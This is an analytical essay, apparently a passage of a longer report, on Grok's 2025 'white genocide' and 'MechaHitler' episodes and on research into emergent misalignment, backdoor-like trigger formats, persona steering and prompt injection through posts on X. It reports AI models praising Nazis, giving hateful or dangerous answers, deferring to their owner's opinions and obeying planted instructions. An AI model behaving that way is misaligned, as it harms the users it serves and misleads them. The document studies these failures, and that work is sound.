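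The senators wrote in their letter that in July Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope "over 100 times in the span of an hour". They did not name the trope, which was presumably "every damn time", or give a source for the count. According to Axios, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council wrote that Grok had used that phrase hundreds of times and that this was not new behavior, although he also blamed prompts that Musk had put in "a few days ago". If he was right that Grok already used the phrase before the update, the update may have made it do so more often.

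Both figures may include posts in which Grok was explaining the phrase, because users kept asking what it meant and Grok quoted it in its answers. A search for the phrase would count those answers along with the original slurs. Many of the explanations were antisemitic too, but replies to questions about one scandal are different evidence from unprompted attacks on many surnames.

Academic collections could provide better counts. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) searched X minute by minute for Grok's replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and collected 452,045 posts, about 5,400 a day on average. The sample covers the South Africa episode but not the July one. They used it to study what people ask Grok, and found that most requests were for information or for checking a claim. Someone could use the same sample to count how many of Grok's replies mentioned South Africa in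 each hour of 14 May, and to check whether any off-topic mentions appeared in the two days before. This would test both Fortune's timing of "last few days" and xAI's of 3:15 AM.

The collection by Migliarini and colleagues covers both episodes, but sampled July more thinly. They gathered up to 300 conversations every six hours for most of the period, but only about 150 in July while they adjusted their software. At that rate, they would have gathered about 400 during the 16 hours when the revived instructions were active. If one conversation in a hundred went badly wrong that day, the collection would contain about four of them, even if xAI had deleted nothing.

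xAI did delete posts in both episodes, including several on 8 July itself, according to CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*. A researcher who searches X afterwards will not find them. Bobek and colleagues also discarded any exchange in which they could not retrieve both the question and the answer, and kept 169,137 pairs, little more than a third of the number of posts they had collected. Deletion was only one of the reasons, but it removed the posts that matter most here.

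The software used by Migliarini and colleagues flagged 366 of Grok's replies as abusive, 0.09 percent of the total, and classified none of them as a threat or as an attack on a group's identity. Yet in July reporters saw Grok recommend a second Holocaust. The researchers acknowledge that moderators may have removed the worst posts before the data collection, and they call their figure a lower bound. The software may also have missed some of the abuse that remained, because "every damn time" contains no slur and looks harmless without its context.

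People saved and shared the replies that shocked them, so screenshots from Tuesday 8 July make Grok look more uniformly hateful than it was. An archive from later in the year has the opposite bias and makes Grok look nearly harmless. A researcher comparing Saturday with Tuesday would need the share of replies that went wrong, and neither source can provide it.

The number of deleted posts may help to date the start of the replies that xAI thought it had to remove. To respect people's right to remove their posts, Migliarini and colleagues published only ID numbers, dates and similar details, so anyone who wants the text must download it from X again. The details include how many posts were missing from each conversation. A jump in that number in conversations from the night of 7 July, compared with the nights before, would point to that night as the start. The count also includes posts that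 users deleted themselves, so a researcher would have to check which of the missing posts were Grok's.

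## Whether such behaviour can arise without an instruction

Grok blamed Jewish executives for the content of Hollywood films about two days before the revived instructions went live. It cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll the morning after the South Africa replies stopped. If xAI had no hidden instruction in force at those times, the replies came from something in the model or in the posts it was reading. Researchers have tested whether a chatbot can start writing hateful or dangerous text that nobody requested. Most of these tests used other companies' models, but one used a later version of Grok.

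### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as how to make a quick buck or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious in ways that a chatbot's makers try to prevent. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

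Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. A model fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. A model fine-tuned on the insecure code also behaved well when the users in the training data had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. The researchers suggested that the difference came from what the code implied about the assistant, since adding flaws nobody requested makes sense only if the assistant means harm.

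In the follow-up, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, since a company's training data would be mostly harmless. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent when the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code, although the prompt didn't ask for anything harmful. They call this conditional misalignment. A company that tested such a model with ordinary questions would find almost nothing wrong, and the problem would appear only if a later change made the prompt resemble the bad training data.

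### A villain among the model's characters

OpenAI researchers repeated the experiment and looked for its cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Each subject's training data made the model broadly misaligned. The model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

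The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components, and compared 2.1 million components before and after fine-tuning. The component that controlled misalignment most strongly responded, in ordinary text, to the speech of morally dubious characters. They named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a cartoonish villain, and weakening it in a fine-tuned model suppressed the misalignment.

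Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many kinds of character from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of these characters in four models with public weights. By strengthening single components of the models, they got misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text behind those components and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model can therefore learn such a character from ordinary web text, without the company adding hateful material.

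The effect is less reliable than these rates suggest. Wang and colleagues found that misaligned answers appeared only once 25 to 75 percent of the training examples were wrong, depending on the subject. When they fine-tuned on text written by people rather than by a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. This matters for Grok because the "politically incorrect" statements that Musk collected from X users in June 2025 were presumably written by people.

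Researchers also disagree about how long emergent misalignment lasts. Wang and colleagues removed almost all of it with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but traces most of that recovery to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. It concludes that the effect is real but more brittle than earlier work implied, and that minor properties of the training data can change the result.

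### A Hitler persona from harmless answers

A separate 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, on what they called weird generalization, came closer to the "MechaHitler" episode. They wrote 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. An answer like that is harmless by itself and true of many people. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on the result. All 90 questions asked for answers in an unusual format. When a later question requested that format, the model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Otherwise it still identified itself as ChatGPT.

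Dubiński and colleagues asked such models "What is your name?" and requested the unusual format. About 31 percent of the answers contained "Hitler". They then tried a known remedy, adding a system prompt during training that explains the odd answers away, in this case "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the new models almost never claimed to be Hitler when they had no system prompt. But with the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some did so in 90 percent of their answers and others never did. An instruction to avoid unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some cases.

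There is no evidence that xAI trained Grok on anything like those 90 examples, and Grok could more easily have learned the name "MechaHitler" from text about the well-known video game it comes from. The experiment is more relevant to prompts. It implies that someone who writes a line asking a chatbot to be funny can't always predict the line's effect from its meaning, because the effect also depends on what the model has learned to associate with those words.

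### xAI's own wording in another company's model

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a system prompt made of two of the three instructions that xAI's ablations had singled out, to tell it like it is and to reflect a post's tone. They gave this prompt to three versions of GPT-4.1 and asked the usual unrelated questions.

xAI's prompt wording did not make the original model misaligned, nor a version fine-tuned on secure code. A third version was fine-tuned on insecure code under a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. Training with that prompt usually keeps a model well behaved once the prompt is removed, but this version gave misaligned answers especially often when given xAI's wording. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which is close to how Musk describes his aims for Grok, elicited some.

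This is the best experimental support so far for Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. It also suggests that he and xAI could both be right. The revived lines could have triggered the posts, as xAI said, but had little effect on a model whose training hadn't left it with a weakness.

But the test left out much of what Grok received on 8 July. Dubiński and colleagues asked single questions, with no thread of hostile posts whose tone the model could copy, and omitted xAI's third line, about replying like a human and staying engaging. An unmodified GPT-4.1 might have behaved worse in a thread full of neo-Nazis, so the result doesn't rule out that the instructions alone caused the replies.

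### Misalignment from examples in the prompt

A few examples of bad answers in the prompt can also make some models misaligned without any fine-tuning, as Afonin and colleagues first reported. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated which features of the prompt matter. They gave models the same eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as earlier answers in a pattern to continue or as documents to consult, and then asked unrelated questions.

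Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when bad advice appeared as answers to continue. The same advice had almost no effect when it appeared as documents. But when the researchers told the model to continue the documents' style and attitude, the rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 68 percent. The same instruction had no effect when the documents contained safe advice, so the increase required both bad examples and an invitation to imitate them.

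That combination resembles xAI's account of what happened in July, when the bot was given hateful posts and an instruction to reflect their tone. Liu and colleagues also tested Grok 4.1, a successor to the models that answered on X that month. Grok was susceptible, though less than Gemini, with gaps of 10.9 points for financial advice and 12.5 points for false beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such effect. Bicking was therefore right that companies' models differ in how far a prompt can push them, but xAI's was not the only susceptible one.

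Grok 4.1's answers also depended on who seemed to have written the bad advice. When the advice appeared as its own earlier answers and the researchers asked it to continue in the same way, up to 35 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When the same text appeared as the output of a tool, such as a search, the figure stayed below 2 percent.

If this result applies to the @grok bot, its threads would have deteriorated mainly after Grok itself wrote something hateful, rather than after users did. xAI hasn't published how its software labelled the posts in a thread in July 2025, though, and the older model may have treated them all alike. A researcher with the deleted threads could test this by comparing the replies that followed a hateful post by Grok with those that followed only hateful posts by users.

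### What carries over to Grok

Outsiders don't have the weights or training data of the model that answered on 8 July, so they can't check it for a component like the toxic persona or find out what xAI had fine-tuned it on. The experiments show that a model can praise Nazis when nobody has asked it to, but their rates can't be applied to Grok.

Emergent misalignment in its general form would make a model behave badly in many areas at once, including medical advice and honesty, in every product that uses it. The strange replies that reporters collected from the weekend of 5 and 6 July were about politics and Jews, and nobody seems to have complained that Grok was telling people to take dangerous medicines. Grok did write violent material on 8 July, but mostly at users' request. The Grok app was reportedly normal throughout. This evidence counts against general misalignment, but much less against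 conditional misalignment, which appears only under certain prompts, because the bot on X had its own prompt.

The weekend replies could also have a simpler cause in training. If xAI had fine-tuned Grok on the statements that Musk solicited in June, some of which were conspiracy theories about Jews, the model would have learned antisemitic claims directly. The behaviour would not be emergent, because the training examples would already contain it. Whether it counted as owner instruction would depend on whether Musk had approved those examples. But xAI has not said that it had used the statements by July, and its 4 July reference to an improved Grok could mean many other things.

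Emergent misalignment does not obviously apply to the May episode. It makes a model malicious across many subjects, while Grok kept returning to one subject and often hedged about it.

### Tufekci on nudging and control

Zeynep Tufekci, who had obtained the supposed South Africa instruction in May, wrote about the July episode in the New York Times. Tufekci (2025), in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, argued that a language model is a "plausibility engine" that produces whatever seems most plausible given an enormous body of text, including the worst of the internet. Companies use system prompts to restrain it, but she called these "just guidelines", unlike the precise instructions in ordinary computer code. She wrote that models "can only be nudged, not controlled or directed".

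Her examples include Microsoft's early chatbot Tay, which quickly began to produce racist and antisemitic posts. In 2024 Google instructed Gemini not to draw only white men, and it produced images of Black Nazis and female popes. She also mentioned the experiment in which light fine-tuning on something unrelated led OpenAI's model to praise Hitler. The Gemini case is especially useful here because Google gave a deliberate instruction, with nearly the opposite purpose to Musk's, and still got a result that embarrassed it. Musk, who was himself trying to nudge his company's model, made partly the same argument when he complained about "garbage" in the foundation model.

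Tufekci blamed the July posts on the public prompt line that allowed politically incorrect claims if they were substantiated. The timing of the posts points more to the revived instructions, but her argument holds whichever was the cause. The requirement for substantiation didn't stop the bot from repeating old slurs about Jewish surnames.

However, she overstates the lack of control. In one of their tests, Liu and colleagues hid requests to imitate bad advice in the text they gave Gemini, and 40 to 56 percent of its answers were misaligned. They then added a one-sentence system message telling the model to treat that text as untrusted evidence, and none of the 105 answers in any version of the test were misaligned, though they didn't test more determined attackers. The New York Times replay of Grok's prompts also found a consistent effect, since xAI's edits moved Grok's answers on economic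 questions to the right.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 resisted the examples that affected Grok 4.1, which suggests that training can limit how much a bad prompt changes a model's behaviour. If developers could only nudge their models, every chatbot should fail about as badly as Grok did when strangers provoked it. Tufekci's argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone at xAI intended the praise of Hitler. It does little to excuse the company, because a developer who knows that prompts work unpredictably has more reason to test them before release.

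### Steering a model towards one subject

A developer can produce a fixation like Grok's in May without writing any instruction. The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot briefly offered to the public in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found millions of features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The company's post *Golden Gate Claude* describes a feature as a combination of artificial neurons that becomes active when the model reads about a particular concept. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

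According to UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), the researchers extracted these features from the model's middle layer. They then used a technique called activation steering, holding the bridge feature at an artificially high value while the model wrote. Later layers therefore received a signal that the bridge was relevant, whatever the user had asked. When Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", supposedly because of the bird's striking orange color.

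On 14 May 2025, while Grok was still bringing up South Africa, Kellogg (2025) proposed in *Bluesky Thread* that xAI had done the same thing. He called the behavior "almost identical" and saw "no other reasonable explanation" for the obsession. He thought engineers could set it up in a day or two, which would suit what he called Musk's whims.

His estimate of the time is plausible. Anthropic's method requires a large catalogue of features, but personality traits can be adjusted with less work using persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Engineers collect answers that display a trait and answers that don't, and record the model's average internal activity for each group, m₁ with the trait and m₀ without it. The difference is a direction, v = m₁ − m₀. Adding αv to the model's internal activity while it writes strengthens the trait if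 α is positive and suppresses it if α is negative. The same subtraction should work for a subject such as South Africa, and the engineers wouldn't have to retrain the model.

The form of the replies fits steering less well. Golden Gate Claude worked the bridge into its answer, naming a pelican after it, whereas Grok answered the baseball question and then changed the subject. One reply that Kellogg offered as evidence is also weak, because Grok mentioned white genocide when a user asked why its posts were being deleted, and the deleted posts were about white genocide. After xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt, steering was no longer needed to explain the episode.

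Steering would have been a deliberate change, not emergent drift, but it would have left no text for users to extract or for xAI to publish on GitHub. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined whether the technique could reduce a model's social biases, and a company could also use it to try to add some.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the "MechaHitler" posts, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought a subscription to the Grok app and saw this on his first attempt. He asked "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The model's trace, the running notes it writes before answering, observed that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then searched X for Musk's posts mentioning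 Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and answered "Israel".

Other users also saw Grok 4 consult Musk's views. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a trace containing the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. Grok did not consult Musk's views when someone asked for the best type of mango.

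A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. These searches are better evidence than Grok's comments because they are recorded actions, and they show that Grok retrieved Musk's posts. It is less clear whether the posts changed its answers, since it might have answered "Israel" without them. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

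Willison rejected the simplest explanation, that Grok had been instructed to follow Musk, and thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended". The system prompt, which Grok repeated when he asked, told it to find sources representing all sides of a controversy. Neither the prompt nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. The prompt also allowed Grok to disclose its guidelines to users who explicitly asked, which would be an odd choice for a company hiding an order. His best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and that its reasoning went from there to Musk's opinions.

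The best support for Willison's reading comes from a change of wording that another user had noticed. When Willison asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X. Although he had asked for one word, it gave a long answer with a table of arguments on both sides. An instruction to follow Musk on controversial subjects should have applied to both questions, but only "Who do you support" asked for Grok's own opinion. Willison described only one run of each wording, however, and Grok's answers vary from run to run, so the comparison should be repeated many times.

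He had less reason to trust that there was no instruction. His post appeared on 11 July, shortly before xAI disclosed that the bot on X had been running with hidden lines in its prompt. But the app he used was a different product, and a model can usually recite text in its prompt. Still, neither the published file nor the recited prompt shows what xAI rewarded in training.

### xAI's explanation and repair

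By 13 July xAI had added a developer's comment on questions of opinion to Grok's prompt. According to The Decoder, the comment said that basing preferences on the public statements of Grok's developers, Musk in particular, was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

Two days later, xAI explained in a post on X that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. According to the post, it also identified itself as Grok 4 by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". This is close to Willison's guess. xAI's fix was the rule about independent analysis that it had just added to the prompt.

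The comment of 13 July is the more revealing of the two, because a promise to fix the underlying model implies that the habit came from its training. xAI had insisted that the cause of the 8 July posts was independent of the model. Grok 4's knowledge of who owns xAI may not be enough to explain the habit. If it were, any chatbot with a search tool and a famous chief executive should look up that person's opinions too. Grok 4's training may have rewarded agreement with xAI, perhaps only as a general loyalty to its developer, without anyone considering how this would affect its answers about Gaza.

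Outsiders could test part of this by using xAI's API with a system prompt that names a different maker. If Grok then searched for the opinions of that company's owner, the result would support Willison's inference from ownership. If it still searched for Musk's, the habit would be more specific to him, though that wouldn't prove that anyone had ordered it.

### The surname

If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 gave its surname as "MechaHitler" because it had no surname and found the meme in a search. The meme was based on an earlier Grok's output, and Grok 4 treated it as a fact about itself. xAI responded by instructing the model to "represent the identity you already know" instead.

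People outside xAI had already shown how easily posts on X could change Grok's answers. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer posted an instruction on X together with a made-up word. When a user put that word in a question to Grok 3, it found the post and followed the instruction, writing a haiku about a product called Glif. Willison, who recorded the trick, called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for this kind of attack. Unlike Stelzer's post, the meme contained no instruction, but strangers' posts determined Grok's answers in both cases.

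Search may also have contributed to another reply that followed Grok 4's release. Tufekci reports that users asked the new model to name, in one word, the group mainly responsible for mass migration to the West, and that it answered "Jews". xAI had disabled the revived instructions by then, so they can't have caused this. Grok 4's prompt did contain the public instruction allowing politically incorrect claims, and a one-word limit leaves little room to dispute the question, though the model could have answered "none". This reply is harder to reconcile with xAI's claim to have found the cause than the surname reply is, because the question wasn't about Grok and so the model wasn't making up for missing information about itself.

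### Drift or the owner's influence

On the available evidence, the searches for Musk's opinions were emergent drift. Nobody has found an order to consult him, the change from "you" to "one" fits an inference by the model better than a rule, and xAI disowned the behavior within days. The disavowal is weak evidence by itself, because the company would have had reason to disown the behavior even if someone had wanted it.

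Musk still influenced the answers. He owned the company and posted constantly on subjects that users asked about, and Grok could search those posts. This does not amount to owner instruction, which requires an order or approval. His opinions could reach users through Grok without his asking for it or even knowing about it.

The repair also made xAI more responsible for the behaviour if it continued. Before 11 July the company could plausibly say that it hadn't noticed, but once it had written in its own prompt that the behaviour was undesirable, leaving it in place would have been a choice.

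## Evidence about Musk's part

Grok could pick up Musk's opinions from X without an order from anyone, but many people who followed the two episodes suspected that he had also given orders. They had no memo or witness to cite, only circumstantial evidence: his reasons for wanting Grok to talk about South Africa, his habit of promising to correct its answers, and his power over the people who wrote its instructions.

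### Musk and South Africa

Musk has accused South African politicians of wanting to destroy the country's white population since at least July 2023, when he told President Cyril Ramaphosa on X that a party was "openly pushing for genocide of white people". In February 2024 he claimed that the likely future leader of South Africa was calling for the genocide of four million whites, referring to Julius Malema, whose party, the Economic Freedom Fighters, sings "Kill the Boer". TechCentral, a South African technology site, wrote that Musk had spent years "trafficking" the white genocide conspiracy theory.

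He also had a business dispute with South Africa. In March 2025 he wrote that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, could not operate there "because I'm not black". South African law requires telecommunications companies to give at least 30 percent of their equity to historically disadvantaged groups. Local media pointed out that Starlink had never submitted a complete license application.

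The closest link between Musk and the May edit is a video he reposted the day before. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, the video showed a road lined with white crosses, and another user had shared it with the claim that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Musk added the words "So many crosses". Users then asked Grok whether the claim was true, and it replied that the crosses belonged to the Witkruis Monument and commemorated farmers of any race. Fact-checkers later traced footage of this kind that Musk had shared to a September 2020 roadside protest, so Grok may have named the wrong place. But the farmer who put up those crosses also said that they honored farmers of all races.

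Grok had therefore publicly contradicted its owner, on a subject he cared about, a day or less before somebody changed its instructions on that subject. That same week, the Trump administration was taking in its first Afrikaner refugees and Musk was travelling in the Middle East with Trump. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the edit were unrelated to these events.

But the motive doesn't identify the editor. An engineer who saw Grok correct Musk and wanted to please him would have chosen the same subject on the same day. So would an employee who disliked Musk and wanted to make his opinions look ridiculous, as the replies about baseball did. Musk's long record on South Africa explains the edit's subject, whichever of these people made it.

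### What commentators suspected

Some users blamed Musk within hours. Neowin's *Altman mocks Musk's Grok AI over its sudden 'white genocide' obsession* (2025) reproduces a post of 14 May that begins "Oh my god Elon programmed Grok to talk about white genocide". Paul Graham, who cofounded the startup investor Y Combinator, was more careful. He wrote that the replies seemed to him like "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch". He hoped he was wrong, because it would be very bad if the people who controlled widely used AIs "editorialized" them on the fly. The next day xAI confirmed a recent edit, which supported his guess about the method, but he hadn't said who was responsible.

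Sam Altman quoted Graham's post and wrote that there were many ways this could have happened and that he was sure xAI would soon provide a full explanation. He then parodied Grok: "As an AI programmed to be maximally truth seeking and follow my instr…" The joke implies that someone had given Grok an order, and most readers would have taken that person to be Musk. Altman disclosed no inside knowledge of xAI, and he had a motive of his own, since he and Musk had co-founded OpenAI and were by then fighting each other in court.

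Raw Story's *'Too tidy'* quotes Nitish Pahwa, who wrote for Slate that xAI's explanation was "a little too tidy" given Musk's history of similar rhetoric. Pahwa also found it hard to believe that one anonymous staff member could steer an $80 billion chatbot without oversight or detection. The February edit weakens this second point, because xAI had already admitted that one employee could add a political instruction to the live prompt.

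The journalist Max Read, whom Platformer quotes, assumed that Musk had tried to manipulate Grok. He thought the attempts might work against Musk, since people who know that an owner controls an AI will be as suspicious of it as of a newspaper or cable channel. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, wrote that everyone had noticed how often Musk shared such claims about South Africa and that Musk had posted several more after Grok's replies, but he didn't accuse Musk directly.

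UnHerd reported a more innocent theory circulating online, that a developer had noticed the rising number of questions about "white genocide" and was reacting to it. This fits the sequence Gizmodo described, in which Musk's post about the crosses sent people to Grok with that question. Companies often patch prompts in response to a sudden rush of questions on one subject. But xAI said publicly that the edit had directed Grok to give a "specific response" and had violated its "core values", which is an odd description of a routine patch gone wrong. The theory therefore explains the subject of the edit better than its content.

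### Complaints and corrections

Gizmodo also cited an earlier example of Musk interfering with a product. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, a tweet by President Joe Biden got 29 million impressions and one by Musk got 9 million. Platformer reported at the time that Musk flew back to Twitter's headquarters in San Francisco to demand changes to the algorithm, and users then saw a flood of his tweets. Musk was therefore willing to order a crude change for personal reasons, and his engineers were willing to make it.

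Musk often criticized Grok publicly. In June 2025 he objected to its answer about political violence and promised to fix it. He had also complained that Grok relied on sources such as Rolling Stone and Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. On 6 July xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. This instruction is so similar to Musk's complaint that whoever wrote it had probably read his posts.

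After the "MechaHitler" posts, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation", according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Musk called this an "idiotic response", as eWeek reported, and promised to fix it by morning. By the next morning, Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favorite subjects.

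This is the best-known example of Grok changing after Musk complained, but Grok could have started mentioning birth rates without being told to. *MechaHitler*, a video by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places the exchange between the shutdown of 8 July and the bot's return, so the new prompt of 11 July may have been the fix that Musk promised. As The Decoder describes it, that prompt dealt with independence and distrust of the mainstream press, and a model told to distrust the press might well stop citing misinformation as a concern. That week, Grok 4 was also looking up Musk's opinions before answering questions about its own. If it did so here, it would have found his posts about fertility without any instruction to mention them. Musk's promise shows that he intended to change the answer, but we can't tell from the new answer how xAI changed it.

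Nobody has published a list of Musk's complaints about Grok that had no effect, so it is hard to judge how reliably his complaints led to changes. Reporters notice when Musk objects to an answer and Grok's answers then change, but they have less reason to write about it when nothing changes. There must have been many such cases, because Platformer found that Grok's answers often contradicted his views, including on immigration and transgender issues, and Grok's answers on social questions still leaned left after the July edits.

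The habit also fits May less well than July. In the summer Musk complained openly and promised a correction, and xAI changed the prompt under its own name. In May, Gizmodo mentions no complaint from him about Grok's answer on the crosses, the edit bypassed review, and xAI disowned it within two days. xAI could have disowned an order from Musk out of embarrassment, but the July posts were embarrassing too, and it restored the line about politically incorrect claims a week after deleting it.

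### The call for "divisive facts"

On 21 June 2025, Musk made his request for "divisive facts", by which he meant politically incorrect but true statements. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* describes the larger plan. A new version, Grok 3.5, which Musk thought he might call Grok 4, would first rewrite the training data, "adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain the model on the result.

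PolitiFact reported that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke doesn't exist, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. A company that wanted true statements would have had to discard many of the replies, and Musk didn't explain who would do this or how. The model meant to correct human knowledge would also have learned from the same text that Musk considered full of garbage, so it might have kept the claims he wanted to remove.

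Musk made the request himself, in public, so it is good evidence that he wanted Grok to hold different political opinions and was prepared to change its training to get them. It isn't evidence that xAI had used the submissions by 5 July, when Grok first blamed Jewish executives for the content of films. Two weeks would be enough to fine-tune a model on a few thousand statements, but hardly enough to rewrite all the training data and train a new model on it.

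Musk had wanted something similar for months without getting it. In February, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, warned that Musk was trying to build a language model that "spouts propaganda in his image". Marcus later concluded in *‘Who controls the past,’ ran the Party slogan, ‘controls the future’* that Musk "couldn't get the vision to work". Musk had shared an answer from Grok that echoed his own opinions, but nobody could reproduce it, and when Marcus tried Grok 3 himself, its answer was much closer to the consensus view. This failure would have given Musk a reason to keep demanding changes and his engineers a reason to try cruder ones.

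### Who could edit the prompt

Little is known about who at xAI had access to Grok's prompt in May. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which the company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. This implies that at least some employees could do so until then. xAI hasn't published how many could, or whether Musk could too.

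Musk wouldn't have needed to edit the prompt himself. 80,000 Hours calls xAI "Elon Musk's game", a company whose operation he controls individually, and an owner in that position can ask an engineer to make a change. His post of 12 July suggests that he did work on the prompt, but he wrote it two months after the South Africa replies and may have become more involved because of the July scandal.

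The May edit was made at 3:15 AM in California, which led to jokes about how late Musk stays up. Gizmodo worked out that it was 1:15 PM in Qatar, where his plane was about to land, so he would have been awake. This removes an objection to his involvement but isn't evidence for it. The hour doesn't rule out an engineer in California either. Mike Liberatore, xAI's chief financial officer for about three months in 2025, wrote that he had worked more than 120 hours a week, seven days a week in the office. If he kept such hours, it would not have been unusual for an engineer to edit a prompt in the middle of the night.

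The missing review also points slightly toward an employee rather than Musk, because an owner has less reason to avoid his company's procedures. If Musk had wanted Grok to treat the genocide claim as true, he could have told his staff to write the line and approve it, and a reviewer would have found it hard to refuse. But people also skip procedures when the owner wants something done immediately, as the Super Bowl episode suggests, and a reviewer might have asked awkward questions about that line.

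### Babuschkin's denial and the guessing employee

Igor Babuschkin's statement that "Elon was not involved at any point" is the most direct denial anyone at xAI gave, but it concerned only the February edit. As the company's chief engineer, he was in a position to know, but he also had an obvious interest in protecting its owner. xAI's May statement did not include a similar denial, perhaps because nobody at the company thought it necessary or because its lawyers preferred not to mention Musk at all. The omission is weak evidence that Musk was involved, since companies leave things out of short statements for many reasons.

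The reports that suspected Musk in May cited no document or named witness connecting him with the edit. Gizmodo, which plainly thought him responsible, conceded that it had no proof. It also said workers might have seen Grok correct him "and wanted to tilt the AI tool in their boss's favor".

Employees may have changed Grok to suit Musk without being told to. This possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets, because xAI has described a case of it. According to Babuschkin, the employee whose change protected Musk and Trump in February believed it would help and didn't ask anyone. Musk posts often, and employees learn from his posts what he wants. If several of them act on what they have learned, Grok will keep going wrong in ways that suit him, and outsiders will see the same pattern as if he had ordered each change. Musk may still bear some responsibility for a workplace where employees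 guess at his wishes, and his public complaints are evidence of that even if he never contacted the employee who made the edit.

The press has often treated the guess as a fact. Raw Story wrote that xAI's official response blamed a "rogue employee", although the company hadn't used those words. By September, The Decoder was writing that "a staffer unilaterally" changed the prompt. Neither offered new evidence about who did it.

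### Former staff

Many of the people who might know what part Musk played have left xAI. Babuschkin resigned in August 2025 to start his own AI safety project. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, and that the company had lost two cofounders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks.

The fullest account from insiders is a Financial Times report, republished as The Irish Times' *Elon Musk hit by exodus of senior staff over burnout and politics* (2025) and based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees of Musk's companies. Some xAI staff had objected to his free speech absolutism and to what they saw as lax user safety as he rushed out new features. One person familiar with the disputes complained that "Elon loyalists who exhibit his traits" were making worrying decisions on safety. According to the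 article, Grok praised Hitler "after Musk ordered changes to make it less 'woke'".

That sentence is the closest thing to testimony that Musk gave an order in July. But it is one clause in a long article about resignations, and the reporters didn't attribute it to anyone. They may have heard it from someone who was in the room or been summarizing Musk's public promises. The word "after" also doesn't establish that the ordered changes caused the praise of Hitler. Musk and xAI declined to comment.

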